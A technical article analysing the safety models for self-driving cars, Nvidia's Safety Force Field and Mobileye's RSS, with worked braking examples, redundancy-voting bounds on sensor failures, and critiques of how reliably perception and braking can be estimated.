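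The shorter proof is by contradiction. Suppose two claimed sets are separate at first and overlap later. By the rule, both road users started their safety procedures before the overlap. Neither set grew from then on, so the two sets could not have begun to overlap, which contradicts the assumption. Since a road user's current position always belongs to its own claimed set, the road users can't collide either.

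This argument covers road users who apply the safety procedure itself. A leading car that speeds up is also obeying the rule, but its claimed set moves forward onto new ground, so it needs a different argument. Let U be the safety potential between road users A and B. By the chain rule of calculus,

dU/dt = (∂U/∂x_A)(dx_A/dt) + (∂U/∂x_B)(dx_B/dt)

The first term is A's contribution to the change in danger, and the second is B's. If A applies its safety procedure, its term is zero or negative, because its claimed set doesn't grow. Under the rule, A may do something else only if its term is then at least as low as it would be under the safety procedure. The same holds for B, so the sum is never positive. A potential that starts at zero therefore stays there, and no collision occurs.

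If B ignores the rule, B's term can be positive and the two may collide, but A will not have added to the danger. This is SFF's counterpart to the RSS guarantee that a compliant car is never responsible for a collision. SFF's obligations also can't conflict in heavy traffic, because a car's safety procedure satisfies the rule with respect to every other road user at once, so the car always has at least one acceptable action.

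### A car cuts in

Suppose car A is driving at 25 m/s in the left lane. Car B, 10 metres ahead in the right lane at 20 m/s, begins to steer left into A's lane. If A brakes at 5 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², A stops in 62.5 metres and B in 25, so A needs a gap of 37.5 metres but has only 10. B's claimed set therefore overlaps A's as soon as B's set extends into A's path.

Nistér and colleagues work through which controls the rule then leaves to each car in a close cut-in of this kind.

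| Control | Car A, already in the lane | Car B, cutting in |
|---|---|---|
| Safety procedure | Allowed | Allowed |
| Steer left | Allowed while braking | Forbidden |
| Steer right | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Accelerate | Forbidden | Allowed |

The two columns differ because A reduces the gap it needs by slowing down, while B reduces that gap by speeding up. If A slows to 20 m/s, the gap falls from 37.5 to 15 metres. If B speeds up to 25 m/s, it falls to 23.4 metres, so B does not have to brake. B must stop moving left, and the easiest way out for both is for B to steer back into its own lane. If another vehicle were close to A's left side, A could not steer away and could only brake hard and follow the road.

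According to Ng, SFF selects from the permitted controls the combination of braking and steering that changes the planner's original command the least. It can correct only the ego vehicle. In Nvidia's software sample, the other vehicles continue uncorrected.

RSS would at first require only B to act. Under SFF, both cars must act as soon as their claimed sets meet, so A must brake even though B is the one driving badly. The patent application suggests assigning fault to whichever road user failed to carry out its procedure, unless the other was travelling at an unreasonable speed. An automated car that kept going straight could therefore be at fault under SFF but not under RSS.

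RSS requires evasive manoeuvres under its fifth rule, whereas SFF permits a swerve that lowers the potential but does not require one. Nistér and colleagues are wary of relying on manoeuvres beyond the safety procedure, because they may not work and may endanger someone else.

### Distances and inputs compared with RSS

RSS checks the lengthwise and sideways distances separately and accepts a situation if either is safe. Nistér and colleagues object that this rules out a manoeuvre that drivers need in slow, dense traffic. For example, a car may be pushing diagonally into a queue at walking pace. Its front corner is four metres ahead of the car it is merging in front of, and half a metre into that car's path. Its rear corner is still level with the other car's front wheels, but well to the side. The two cars overlap in both the lengthwise and the sideways measurements, although their outlines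 are well apart. SFF compares the outlines as they move through space and time, and at this speed the claimed sets extend only a little way beyond the cars. Ng adds that where lane markings are missing, as in a car park, it isn't obvious which direction counts as sideways. However, SFF's joint calculation takes more computing power.

SFF also needs fewer inputs for its collision check.

| Input | RSS | SFF collision check |
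|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and outline of each road user | Needed | Needed |
| Type of road user | Needed | Needed, to choose its safety procedure |
| Shape of the lanes | Needed on marked roads | Optional, useful at high speed |
| Priority, signs and traffic lights | Needed at junctions | Handled in a separate layer |

The separate layer decides who should give way, which can involve local customs, maps and signs that apply only at certain hours. Nistér and colleagues define yielding as driving so that SFF never has to constrain the other road user, with enough margin to make the intention clear. A car that stops in the middle of a junction, for instance, can obey SFF while breaking the traffic rules, and every other car must still avoid it.

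This separation limits the harm from some perception errors. If the software reads a red light as green, the ego vehicle may enter the junction when it shouldn't, but the collision check still applies to any crossing car in the object list. In that case, the guarantee also depends on the crossing driver, who has a green light and may not expect to brake.

The separation is weaker on fast roads. On a motorway bend, a safety procedure that goes straight ahead would claim space in the neighbouring lane, so Nvidia's engineers let the procedure follow the road. The procedure then depends on lane markings or a detailed map. Nistér and colleagues note that cars usually have less redundancy in perceiving paths than in perceiving obstacles.

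### When the measurements are uncertain

Nistér and colleagues deal with imperfect perception by distinguishing uncertainty from error. A measurement is uncertain when it is imprecise but the true value lies within a known range.

The perception software supplies a confidence interval for each object's shape, position, speed and acceleration. SFF calculates with the worst values in those intervals. It enlarges the object's outline and assumes that the object is as close to the ego vehicle, and approaching it as fast, as the intervals allow.

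Suppose the ego vehicle is following at 25 m/s and estimates that the car ahead is 26 metres away and also travelling at 25 m/s. Leaving response time aside, it needs a gap of 23.4 metres, so on these estimates it does not have to brake. But if the distance could be wrong by 2 metres and the other car's speed by 1 m/s, SFF must use a gap of 24 metres and a speed of 24 m/s. The leading car would then stop in 36 metres instead of 39.1, so the ego vehicle would need a gap of 26.5 metres. That is more than 24, so it would have to brake.

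This preserves the guarantee if the true values lie inside the intervals. How often they do depends on the confidence level and on whether the perception software estimates its uncertainty correctly. Even when the software is well calibrated, a 95 percent interval should miss the true value one time in twenty. Wider intervals miss less often but make the car brake in more situations that are safe.

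### When the object list is wrong

Confidence intervals can't account for a pedestrian the perception system has missed. Nistér and colleagues class missed objects, ghosts, misclassifications and values outside their intervals as errors, and they handle these with redundancy, using three or more perception systems that each produce their own picture of the surroundings. SFF calculates a set of acceptable controls from each picture, and the car may use any control that appears in the majority of these sets.

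Voting on controls has an advantage over voting on objects because the systems don't have to identify an obstacle the same way. One may report a pedestrian and another an unidentified obstacle, but both will rule out accelerating towards it. If only one of three systems is wrong, any control that wins the vote is allowed by at least one correct system, so the guarantee still holds. But if two systems miss the same pedestrian, they outvote the one that detects her. The value of the vote therefore depends on how often the systems fail together, which is also the central issue in Mobileye's use of majority voting.

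Nvidia implemented at least some of these ideas in software. Its *Safety Force Field Interface*, a reference for programmers, describes a "voting" option that passes on three separate sets of control constraints. Developers can also make the claimed sets expand over time to allow for uncertainty and response time, although Nvidia's *Safety Force Field Workflow* lists this expansion as off by default.

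Some of the other settings can work against the cautious treatment of uncertainty. One optional filter keeps only road users that are nearby and whose speed the software has measured with high confidence. This would reduce braking for objects that aren't there, but it also drops real objects whose speed is uncertain, whereas the edge-of-interval method would keep them and assume the worst. Another setting makes the module ignore obstacles that aren't moving. The module also considers only obstacles within 120 metres. With the braking values used here, two oncoming cars each travelling at 25 m/s need 125 metres to stop, so the rule would require braking before the module considered the other car. Harder braking would shorten that distance. The documentation belongs to a release marked for test and development only, so these settings may differ from those in any car on the road.

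Little published evidence supports the perception steps. At the launch, Nvidia (2019) described SFF as "Mathematically Rigorous and Validated in Simulation", and Verdict reported that the simulations covered motorway and urban scenarios. Neither the introduction by Nistér and colleagues nor the interface documentation gives a confidence level, a rate of missed objects or a measurement of how often two perception systems fail at once. The method for handling errors is clear, but these documents do not contain enough information to work out how safe it makes a car.

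### The dispute over originality

A week after Nvidia launched SFF in March 2019, Mobileye accused Nvidia of copying RSS. In *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), Mobileye called SFF a "close replica" and compared the two models term by term. It matched SFF's safety procedure to RSS's proper response and SFF's critical moment to RSS's danger threshold, and said that SFF repeats all five of RSS's common-sense rules. Mobileye also said that Nvidia had approached it in 2018 about working together on safety and then backed out.

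Nvidia presented SFF as the first model of its kind, and its documents date the work to well before the launch. Nistér and colleagues cite an Nvidia paper containing the full mathematics, which they date to 2017, and the patent application traces back to a provisional filing on 2 February 2018. Neither date shows that Nvidia had the idea before Mobileye published RSS in 2017.

RSS and the Safety Force Field both assume limits on other people's braking, require action at the last safe moment and guarantee no collisions if everyone complies. They also give the same distance for one car following another. But the Safety Force Field differs in substance in its safety potential, its joint treatment of space and time, and the duty it places on both parties in a cut-in. Mobileye's term-by-term comparison leaves out these differences.

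Mobileye's stronger complaint was that Nvidia had not specified the safety procedure, apart from one example too simple to be useful, and that nobody could build or assess the system without a specified procedure. The patent application, published that August, gave an explicit formula for a simple procedure, and the later software documentation offered three steering options. Nvidia still left developers to choose the braking limits.

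### What Nvidia uses now

SFF was available to developers in late 2020, according to the date on Nvidia's *actuation Directory Reference* (2020), which is part of the same software release. Nvidia's recent safety documents are about Halos, a collection of hardware, software and testing services that it announced in March 2025. The company's safety report from that month describes Halos, redundant perception and end-to-end driving at length but does not mention SFF, although Nvidia lists IEEE 2846 among the standards it has contributed to. The Halos product brief of May 2025, a June 2026 post on robotaxi software and the company's current page on vehicle safety do not mention SFF either.

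Nvidia designed SFF as an independent safety check, and its driving software still includes such a check. In the product brief, Nvidia (2025) shows an end-to-end model running beside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails look for anomalies and uncertainty, then pass on either the end-to-end model's validated plan or a fallback plan. Converge Digest likewise describes Nvidia's driving software as an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack".

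In the June 2026 post, Nvidia describes these guardrails as deterministic and rule-based. They include emergency braking, lane departure warnings and collision warnings, and developers can combine them with Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of end-to-end driving models. Nvidia's current safety page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". SFF would fit either description, and its methods may still be used in Halos under another name. Nvidia's documents don't establish that they are, or that the current checks use claimed sets or the safety potential.

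The case for keeping such checks has, if anything, become stronger. Marco Pavone, who leads Nvidia's research on autonomous vehicles, said in Nvidia's launch announcement for Halos that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers can't verify the perception and planning of these systems separately, so a separate rule-based check has to catch bad plans. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that several European carmakers were building on Nvidia's hardware by October 2026, though none of the projects was yet a full commercial service.

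A rule-based check that runs alongside an end-to-end model still needs its own list of objects, and Nvidia includes "world model perception" in the same layer as the guardrails.

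## Mobileye's answer to sensing errors: independent subsystems and a majority vote

The RSS paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has a section on sensing, which sets out how accurate the object list must be and proposes a way to make dangerous errors extremely rare. It treats comfort and safety separately, because many errors only make the ride a little less comfortable.

### Errors that affect comfort

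Mobileye's planner gives each possible action a score, Q(s, a), for how well action a would turn out if the true state of the road were s. It picks the action with the highest score, but it has to work from the world model ŝ instead of s. Let π(ŝ) be the action it picks and π(s) the one it would have picked with perfect information. The world model is good enough if

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

The chosen action may differ from the ideal one, as long as it is at most ε worse on the real road. No sensing system achieves this every time, so the paper allows a small probability δ of failure. A system that meets both limits is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a term from machine learning theory. Developers can set several pairs of ε and δ, so that mild mistakes may happen fairly often and serious ones only rarely.

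This definition judges an error by its effect on the driving, which matters in the earlier example of a stopped car 150 metres ahead. Affordable sensors can't locate that car to within 10 centimetres, but they can locate it to within 10 percent, or 15 metres. The five-metre error that puts the car on the hard shoulder instead of in the ego vehicle's lane is only 3.3 percent, well within that tolerance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position in lane widths. In a 3.5-metre lane, the same error is 1.4 lane widths, which is large. They prove that the system is PAC if errors in these units are small enough and the score changes only gradually with them.

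That result covers inaccurate measurements. Missed objects, ghost objects and misread traffic lights count towards δ if they affect the drive at all. The definition doesn't guarantee that δ is small, so safety needed a separate argument.

### Errors that affect safety

A safety-critical miss occurs when the sensing system reports a dangerous situation as safe, so nothing triggers the proper response. A safety-critical ghost occurs when the system reports a safe situation as dangerous, which can cause needless hard braking.

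Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the probability of such mistakes to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which they compare to the chance of a wing coming off an aircraft in flight. At this rate, an American driver, who spends less than 300 hours a year on the road, would expect one accident every 3.3 million years. Even with offline testing, checking the rate directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or a year of recording by 3.3 million cars.

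### The majority vote

Mobileye's solution is to build three subsystems separately, each relying on a different technology. Each one classifies the current situation as dangerous or safe, and the car goes with the majority. (Nvidia's three-way vote is similar but compares permitted controls.)

Let p be an upper limit on the probability that any one subsystem has a safety-critical miss, and also on the probability that it has a ghost. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. For any pair, i and j, the paper assumes that

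P(i and j both miss) ≤ c × P(i misses) × P(j misses) ≤ cp²

The factor c is 1 if the failures are independent and higher if they tend to coincide. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the probability that the vote misses a danger is at most 3cp². This is an upper bound because adding the probabilities for the pairs counts three times the case where all three subsystems miss the danger. The same reasoning gives at most 3cp² for ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp².

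With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Engineers can test each subsystem separately, and showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ takes on the order of 10⁵ hours, ten thousand times fewer than a billion. The derivation is correct, so the result depends on whether c is close to 1.

### How much dependence the bound allows

If p is 10⁻⁵, the bound meets the target only when c is below about 1.7, which is a strict condition. If a share f of one subsystem's failures coincides with failures of another, both fail with probability fp, so c = f/p.

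| Share of failures in common | c | Bound, 6cp² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (independent) | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the subsystems share 1 percent of their failures, the bound is 600 times the target. To meet the target, they could share at most about one failure in 60,000.

Dependence can also reduce the benefit of improving the subsystems. Substituting c = f/p turns the bound into 6fp. If f stays the same, making every subsystem ten times more reliable lowers the bound by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred if failures were independent.

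Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend independence by comparing how sensors fail. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cameras and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report ghosts because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since the bound treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors don't combine to produce a wrong majority. They add that in thick fog the affected subsystems will report danger at high speeds, so the car will slow down and an unnecessary emergency stop will do little harm.

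These are good reasons to expect c to be far below its maximum of 1/p, but not to expect it to be below 1.7. Failures can be correlated even when the sensors have no fault in common, because some conditions are harder for all of them. Suppose every failure occurs in the most difficult 1 percent of driving hours, and within those hours the subsystems fail independently. An overall failure rate of 10⁻⁵ then means a rate of 10⁻³ in the difficult hours. Two subsystems fail together with probability 0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, so c is 100.

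### Why testing p does not test c

In 10⁵ hours of recordings, a subsystem with p = 10⁻⁵ will have about one miss. That is just enough to estimate p roughly, but far too little to estimate the share of its misses that another subsystem also makes. Even if that share were 1 percent, a given pair would miss the same danger only once in ten million hours, so a test of 10⁵ hours would almost certainly contain no joint misses, whether c was 1 or 1,000.

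Directly testing whether c is below 1.7 would require showing that each pair of subsystems fails together less than once in about six billion hours. That would take more driving than the billion hours the vote was meant to avoid.

Joint misses are also harder to find in the recordings. Disagreement between subsystems automatically flags a pedestrian that only one of them missed, but engineers need some other record of what was on the road to find a pedestrian that all of them missed.

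### What p counts

The paper is also unclear about the units of p. Its introduction says that 10⁵ hours of data are enough, but its sensing section says 10⁵ "examples". Mobileye's planner makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, or 36,000 an hour, so 10⁵ decisions take less than three hours. If p were 10⁻⁵ per decision, each subsystem could fail about once every three hours. The bound of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision would add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 20,000 times the target.

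Reading p as a probability per hour fits the target better, but p² is then the probability that two subsystems both fail at some point in the same hour. The vote is only compromised if the two failures overlap, so for independent failures the hourly calculation is too pessimistic, by an amount that depends on how long each failure lasts.

Weast's version, which has two subsystems, has the same problem. Each subsystem goes 10⁴ hours between failures on average, and he multiplies these figures to get 10⁸ hours between joint failures. But the result depends on the unit of time. In minutes, each figure is 6 × 10⁵, and multiplying them gives 3.6 × 10¹¹ minutes, or six billion hours, which is sixty times longer. A correct calculation has to specify how close together two failures must be to count as simultaneous.

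It would make more sense to define p per dangerous encounter, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and multiply by the number of encounters per hour. This avoids the problem with time, but it makes independence harder to defend, because in each encounter all the sensors face the same object in the same place and weather.

### Does comfortable driving leave enough margin?

Measurement errors can also cause safety-critical misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this unlikely because, "in most cases", a car that drives comfortably stays far from the minimum safe distance.

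That is plausible for steady driving. With both cars at 25 m/s, the safe distance in the earlier worked example was 44 metres, so a car following at 60 metres could overestimate the gap by 10 percent without immediate consequence. But an emergency uses up that margin. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the measurements are exact, the gap becomes unsafe after 0.64 seconds and the proper response begins. If the software overestimates the gap by 10 percent, the response begins 0.23 seconds later, when the gap is 5.7 metres too short. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the ego vehicle then hits the other car at about 27 km/h.

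Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so their errors should usually be well below 10 percent. Two of the three subsystems would also have to make the mistake. But other drivers can remove a comfortable margin at any moment by braking or cutting in, and an argument that holds only in "most cases" is weak support for a target of one in a billion.

### Published evidence on shared failures

The RSS paper gives no measured value for c, and there are few published measurements of how often cameras, radar and lidar fail together. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) covers the problem in detail. It describes the safety case for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives without supervision in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

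They illustrate the appeal of a two-out-of-three vote with invented numbers. In encounters with 1,000 pedestrians, a camera misses none, a lidar misses one and a radar misses two. If these miss rates are adjusted slightly upward for the limited data and the errors are assumed to be independent, a system using the vote would fail to brake for about 1.1 in 100,000 pedestrians. Testing the system only as a whole, rather than sensor by sensor, would take about 100 times as many encounters to support the same estimate.

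But the estimate is sensitive to the assumption. If the sensor with two misses also missed a tenth of the pedestrians that the sensor with one miss failed to detect, the failure rate would be almost 20 times higher. A test in which one sensor missed only one pedestrian could not rule that out.

Werling and colleagues don't rely on independence in their full method. They point out that radar and lidar software can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car. The RSS paper's comparison of sensors leaves out this kind of shared failure. In their framework, engineers train each sensor's software on separate data to reduce such failures. They also stage rare situations on a test track, vary factors such as speed and rain, and estimate each sensor's performance for each type of situation.

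This approach is better than multiplying overall failure rates because it looks for shared causes and includes them in the calculation, but it can only include causes that somebody has identified. Werling and colleagues say that different kinds of sensor can reduce common influences but not eliminate them, and that dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures. They don't report a measured rate of joint failure for BMW's car.

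### True Redundancy

Mobileye developed the idea into a two-subsystem design it calls True Redundancy. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) reported an early version, with cameras as the main sensors and radar and lidar as backup. It also noted that Mobileye had an interest in this arrangement, since its technology and patents are based on cameras.

In Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one subsystem builds a complete world model from cameras and another builds one from radar and lidar, whereas many developers combine the data from all their sensors into a single model. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, as of December 2020 the company was running one test fleet with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar, and applied the RSS rules to each world model independently. Mobileye later put both subsystems into one prototype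 and tested it on roads in Israel.

The claimed reduction in test data is a factor of roughly ten thousand, about the same as in the RSS paper. Mobileye says that tens of thousands of hours are enough to validate each subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for a combined system. These numbers fit the same squaring of failure rates and depend on the same assumption. Mobileye says on its safety methodology page that separating the sensors increases independence "in the sense that" the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, which amounts to setting c to 1. Measuring how often both subsystems miss the same object requires both to observe the same drive, so two fleets driving at different times and places can measure only each subsystem's own failure rate.

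Two subsystems also can't form a majority when they disagree. If the car responds whenever either one reports danger, the probability of a miss is at most cp², but the probability of a ghost can be as high as 2p. Those ghosts matter less if they mainly affect comfort, as Weast argues, than if they are dangerous, as the RSS paper says.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

In November 2024, Mobileye described a design that again has three parts. A majority vote works for deciding whether to brake, because three yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, but it doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers. For example, three subsystems may place the edge of a lane in three different positions, and the RSS rules depend on where the lane is.

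In the new design, a Primary system proposes a path and a Guardian checks whether it is safe. If the Guardian rejects the path, the car follows a Fallback system's path instead. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows their decision. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which necessarily agrees with one of them.

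The design can fail in three ways:

- The Primary proposes a dangerous path and the Guardian wrongly accepts it.
- The Primary proposes a dangerous path, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback's path is dangerous too.
- The Primary proposes a safe path, the Guardian wrongly rejects it, and the Fallback's path is dangerous.

Each requires two parts to fail, so the probability of failure is again at most 3cp², with the same unknown c. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, emphasised this two-failure requirement in a January 2025 talk, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond.”* Extending the vote to decisions such as where to steer is an improvement, but it provides no new evidence that the parts are independent. Switching from one system to another can also fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of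 backup strategies, notes that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect such failures.

The talk also separated rare, unpredictable errors from errors that are easy to reproduce on a test track. Mobileye uses redundancy against the rare ones. For the reproducible ones, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road, it follows an existing standard for finding and removing weaknesses in a system's intended behaviour. This is sensible, because a majority vote is unlikely to correct an error that two subsystems make every time.

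### A lower target

Mobileye's stated target has also changed. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls for a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers and the elimination of "unreasonable risk". The company must state openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

The numerical part is much easier to meet than the original target. Under the RSS paper's estimate of one fatal accident per million hours for human drivers, the limit rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. With p = 10⁻⁵, c can be as high as about 1,700, so subsystems can share about one in 60 of their failures instead of one in 60,000. This assumption is far more believable, though it still needs evidence. However, meeting the looser limit would no longer support the thousandfold improvement over human drivers that the RSS paper set out to achieve.

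### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

True Redundancy is still part of Mobileye's technology. The company's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, lists it under "Compound AI", Mobileye's term for a system built from several AI components, and says that multiple levels of redundancy support a "quadratic improvement in precision". The p² in the bound would give a quadratic improvement if c stayed constant, but if the subsystems share a fixed percentage of their failures, the improvement is only linear.

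Mobileye's chips are in more than 230 million vehicles, but most of its business doesn't test the claim. Nearly all of its revenue comes from driver assistance, where a human driver is the backup. The company says its products rely mainly on cameras, either alone or with radar and lidar for redundancy. It has also developed an imaging radar for autonomous driving. aeemobility's *Mobileye* says this radar should recognise stationary vehicles under a bridge, which could reduce the shared weakness that Werling and colleagues describe.

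Mobileye Drive, the company's system for driverless vehicles, uses the full set of sensors. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes it as combining cameras, radar, lidar and maps. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA uses Mobileye's technology in its self-driving ID. Buzz vans. Popa (2026) reported in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* that MOIA was offering free rides in Hamburg in July 2026, with safety operators on board, and planned to launch in the United States later that year. By October, Herger (2026) was questioning in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* whether Volkswagen would stay with Mobileye or switch to its competitor Wayve.

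Mobileye also plans to run its own robotaxi service in an American city from 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Cars that carry all the sensors on every trip could finally supply data on joint failures, but slowly. A thousand robotaxis driving ten hours a day would cover about 3.7 million hours a year. If p is 10⁻⁵ and two subsystems share 1 percent of their misses, that fleet would take almost three years, on average, to encounter one joint miss by that pair.

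## The objection: the proof covers the world model, not the road

Mobileye's redundant subsystems may make perception errors rare, but the RSS proof still covers only the situation in the world model. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) make this objection in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, which came from a joint project with Intel, which also funded the research. They set out to check RSS from outside and improve it. They point out that the rules need correct measurements as well as correct physics, and conclude that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety.

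### Grip, slopes and other people's brakes

The safe-distance formula treats both cars' braking rates as known constants. Koopman and colleagues trace these rates to the force between tyre and road, which cannot exceed the coefficient of friction times the force pressing the tyre down. On a downhill slope, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards. If grip limits braking in the earlier worked example, a 10 percent downhill gradient reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s² and increases the safe distance from 44.0 to 55.9 metres.

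Bends also use up grip, because the tyres have to turn the car while slowing it. At 25 m/s on a bend with a radius of 200 metres, turning takes 3.1 m/s². Tyres that can provide 5 m/s² in total have only 3.9 m/s² left for braking.

The ego vehicle can't look up how hard the car in front can brake either. Most cars aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some materials have a friction coefficient above 1. Setting a rigorous limit on braking would therefore require restricting which tyres people may fit. The ego vehicle itself may brake less hard than expected because of overheated brakes, worn tread or a splash from a puddle. Even an accurate average of the road surface's friction may not help, because braking depends on the patch under each tyre. The car in front may brake on a cleared track through snow while the ego vehicle, slightly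 to one side, brakes on ice.

### Noisy measurements

Koopman and colleagues argue that any series of sensor readings has some chance of being wildly wrong. Filtering makes such a series less likely but not impossible, so sensor noise alone rules out a perfect proof of safety for a real car.

A car can wait for more readings before it trusts them, but waiting uses time it needs for braking. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second, one in a thousand is wildly wrong, and the errors are independent. A run of three bad readings then occurs about once in 28,000 hours. To get below one bad run in a billion hours, Mobileye's original target, the car would have to wait for five readings, which takes half a second. Adding that to the response time in the worked example raises the safe distance from 44.0 to 65.8 metres. If errors tend to cluster, as they may in fog, even five readings won't be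 enough.

Random scatter of this kind is called aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as a wrong model of the road or a type of object that is new to the software. More readings of the same scene don't remove it.

### A collision midway through braking

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give an unsafe answer even with perfect measurements. This happens when the ego vehicle has better brakes than the car in front, so the gap is smallest partway through the braking.

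Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the loaded lorry in front can brake at only 5 m/s². Both are travelling at 25 m/s, and the response time and acceleration are the same as before. The formula gives −5.7 metres, which counts as zero, so it allows the ego vehicle to follow at any distance. But during the half-second response time the ego vehicle accelerates while the lorry brakes, so the gap shrinks by 1.0 metre and the ego vehicle ends up 4 m/s faster than the lorry. The gap shrinks by a further 2.7 metres in the 1.3 seconds the ego vehicle then takes to match the lorry's speed. The ego vehicle therefore hits the lorry if it started less than 3.7 metres behind. If the ego vehicle had been travelling at 27 m/s and the lorry still at 25 m/s, the formula would give 2.1 metres, but the true requirement would be 8.0 metres.

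To correct this, Koopman and colleagues calculate a second distance:

d₂ = (v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a_accel + a_max,brake)ρ² + [(v_r − v_f) + (a_accel + a_max,brake)ρ]² / (2(a_min,brake − a_max,brake))

The first two terms give how much the gap shrinks during the response time, and the last gives how much it shrinks afterwards, until the speeds match. The safe distance is then the larger of d₂ and the RSS distance. The correction applies only if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the one in front, is faster when it begins to brake, and matches the other's speed before either stops.

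This doesn't refute the RSS proof, which assumes that the ego vehicle has the weaker brakes. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention this condition only partway through the proof and not in the lemma, so an engineer who copied the formula from the lemma could easily miss it. Later authors state the condition openly. Hasuo calls it "crucial", and Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, list it among the preconditions of the lengthwise rules' proof, which they checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

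Developers can easily meet the condition by assuming that every vehicle ahead may brake harder than their own. The formula is then also safe behind a lorry, because weaker braking by the vehicle in front leaves more room to stop. The condition becomes harder to meet when the software tries to shorten the gap by estimating how hard the particular vehicle ahead can brake.

### What perception errors do to the safe distance

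In the original worked example, with both cars at 25 m/s, a perception error changes the true gap at which the ego vehicle starts its proper response. The last column of the table gives the speed at which the ego vehicle hits the other car in the worst case RSS allows for.

| Error | True gap when the response starts | Gap needed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 m | 44.0 m | No collision |
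| Front car's speed read 2 m/s too low | 50.0 m | 44.0 m | No collision |
| Gap read 2 m too long | 42.0 m | 44.0 m | 16 km/h |
| Ego vehicle's own speed read 1 m/s too low | 38.3 m | 44.0 m | 27 km/h |
| Front car's speed read 2 m/s too high | 37.5 m | 44.0 m | 29 km/h |
| Stopped car read as moving at 25 m/s | 44.0 m | 83.1 m | 71 km/h |
| Stopped car missed altogether | No response | 83.1 m | 90 km/h |

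Reading the front car's speed as 27 m/s instead of 25 m/s overestimates its braking distance by 6.5 metres. Reading a stopped car as moving at 25 m/s overestimates its braking distance by 39.1 metres.

If the gap is s metres too short, the ego vehicle still needs s metres to stop when it reaches the other car, and hits it at √(2 × 5 × s) metres per second. Impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall, so small errors have a disproportionately large effect. A shortfall of 2 metres gives an impact at 16 km/h, and a shortfall about twenty times as large gives one at 71 km/h. These are worst cases, and an ego vehicle that brakes sooner or harder may avoid the collision.

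If the software misses the stopped car entirely, it calculates no safe distance to it, and the ego vehicle continues at full speed. If the software detects the car late, at 60 metres, the rules require immediate braking, but the ego vehicle is by then 23.1 metres too close and may hit the car at 55 km/h.

A false detection can cause needless braking. If the software reports a stopped car 80 metres ahead on an empty road, the rules require the car to brake at 5 m/s² or more after the response time.

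### Worst-case values make the car too cautious

One response is to choose parameters so pessimistic that the real values can never be worse. Koopman and colleagues use the example of an icy valley to show that even a large gap between vehicles can be too small. The ego vehicle starts downhill on dry tarmac, a long way behind another car, then meets ice and slides to the bottom. The other car has already slid through the valley and partway up the far side. It slides back down, and the two collide at the bottom.

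Cars slide backwards down icy hills, so a proof for all conditions has to allow for it. But other drivers won't tolerate a car that leaves a kilometre-long gap in front of it on a warm summer day. Even less extreme assumptions are impractical. For a car on ice behind one that can stop almost instantly, with both travelling at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of 727 metres. A lane of cars that far apart would carry about 120 cars an hour, compared with about 1,800 at the 44.0-metre distance in the worked example.

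### Micro operational design domains

Koopman and colleagues didn't want to put probability distributions into the RSS equations, because that could remove much of the benefit of having a proof. They also objected to choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, which they said "simply buries the problem". Instead, they proposed dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which developers intend an automated car to drive, into many small regions called micro operational design domains. Each region has strict limits on the quantities that matter. One might cover dry, flat roads, and another steep, icy hills.

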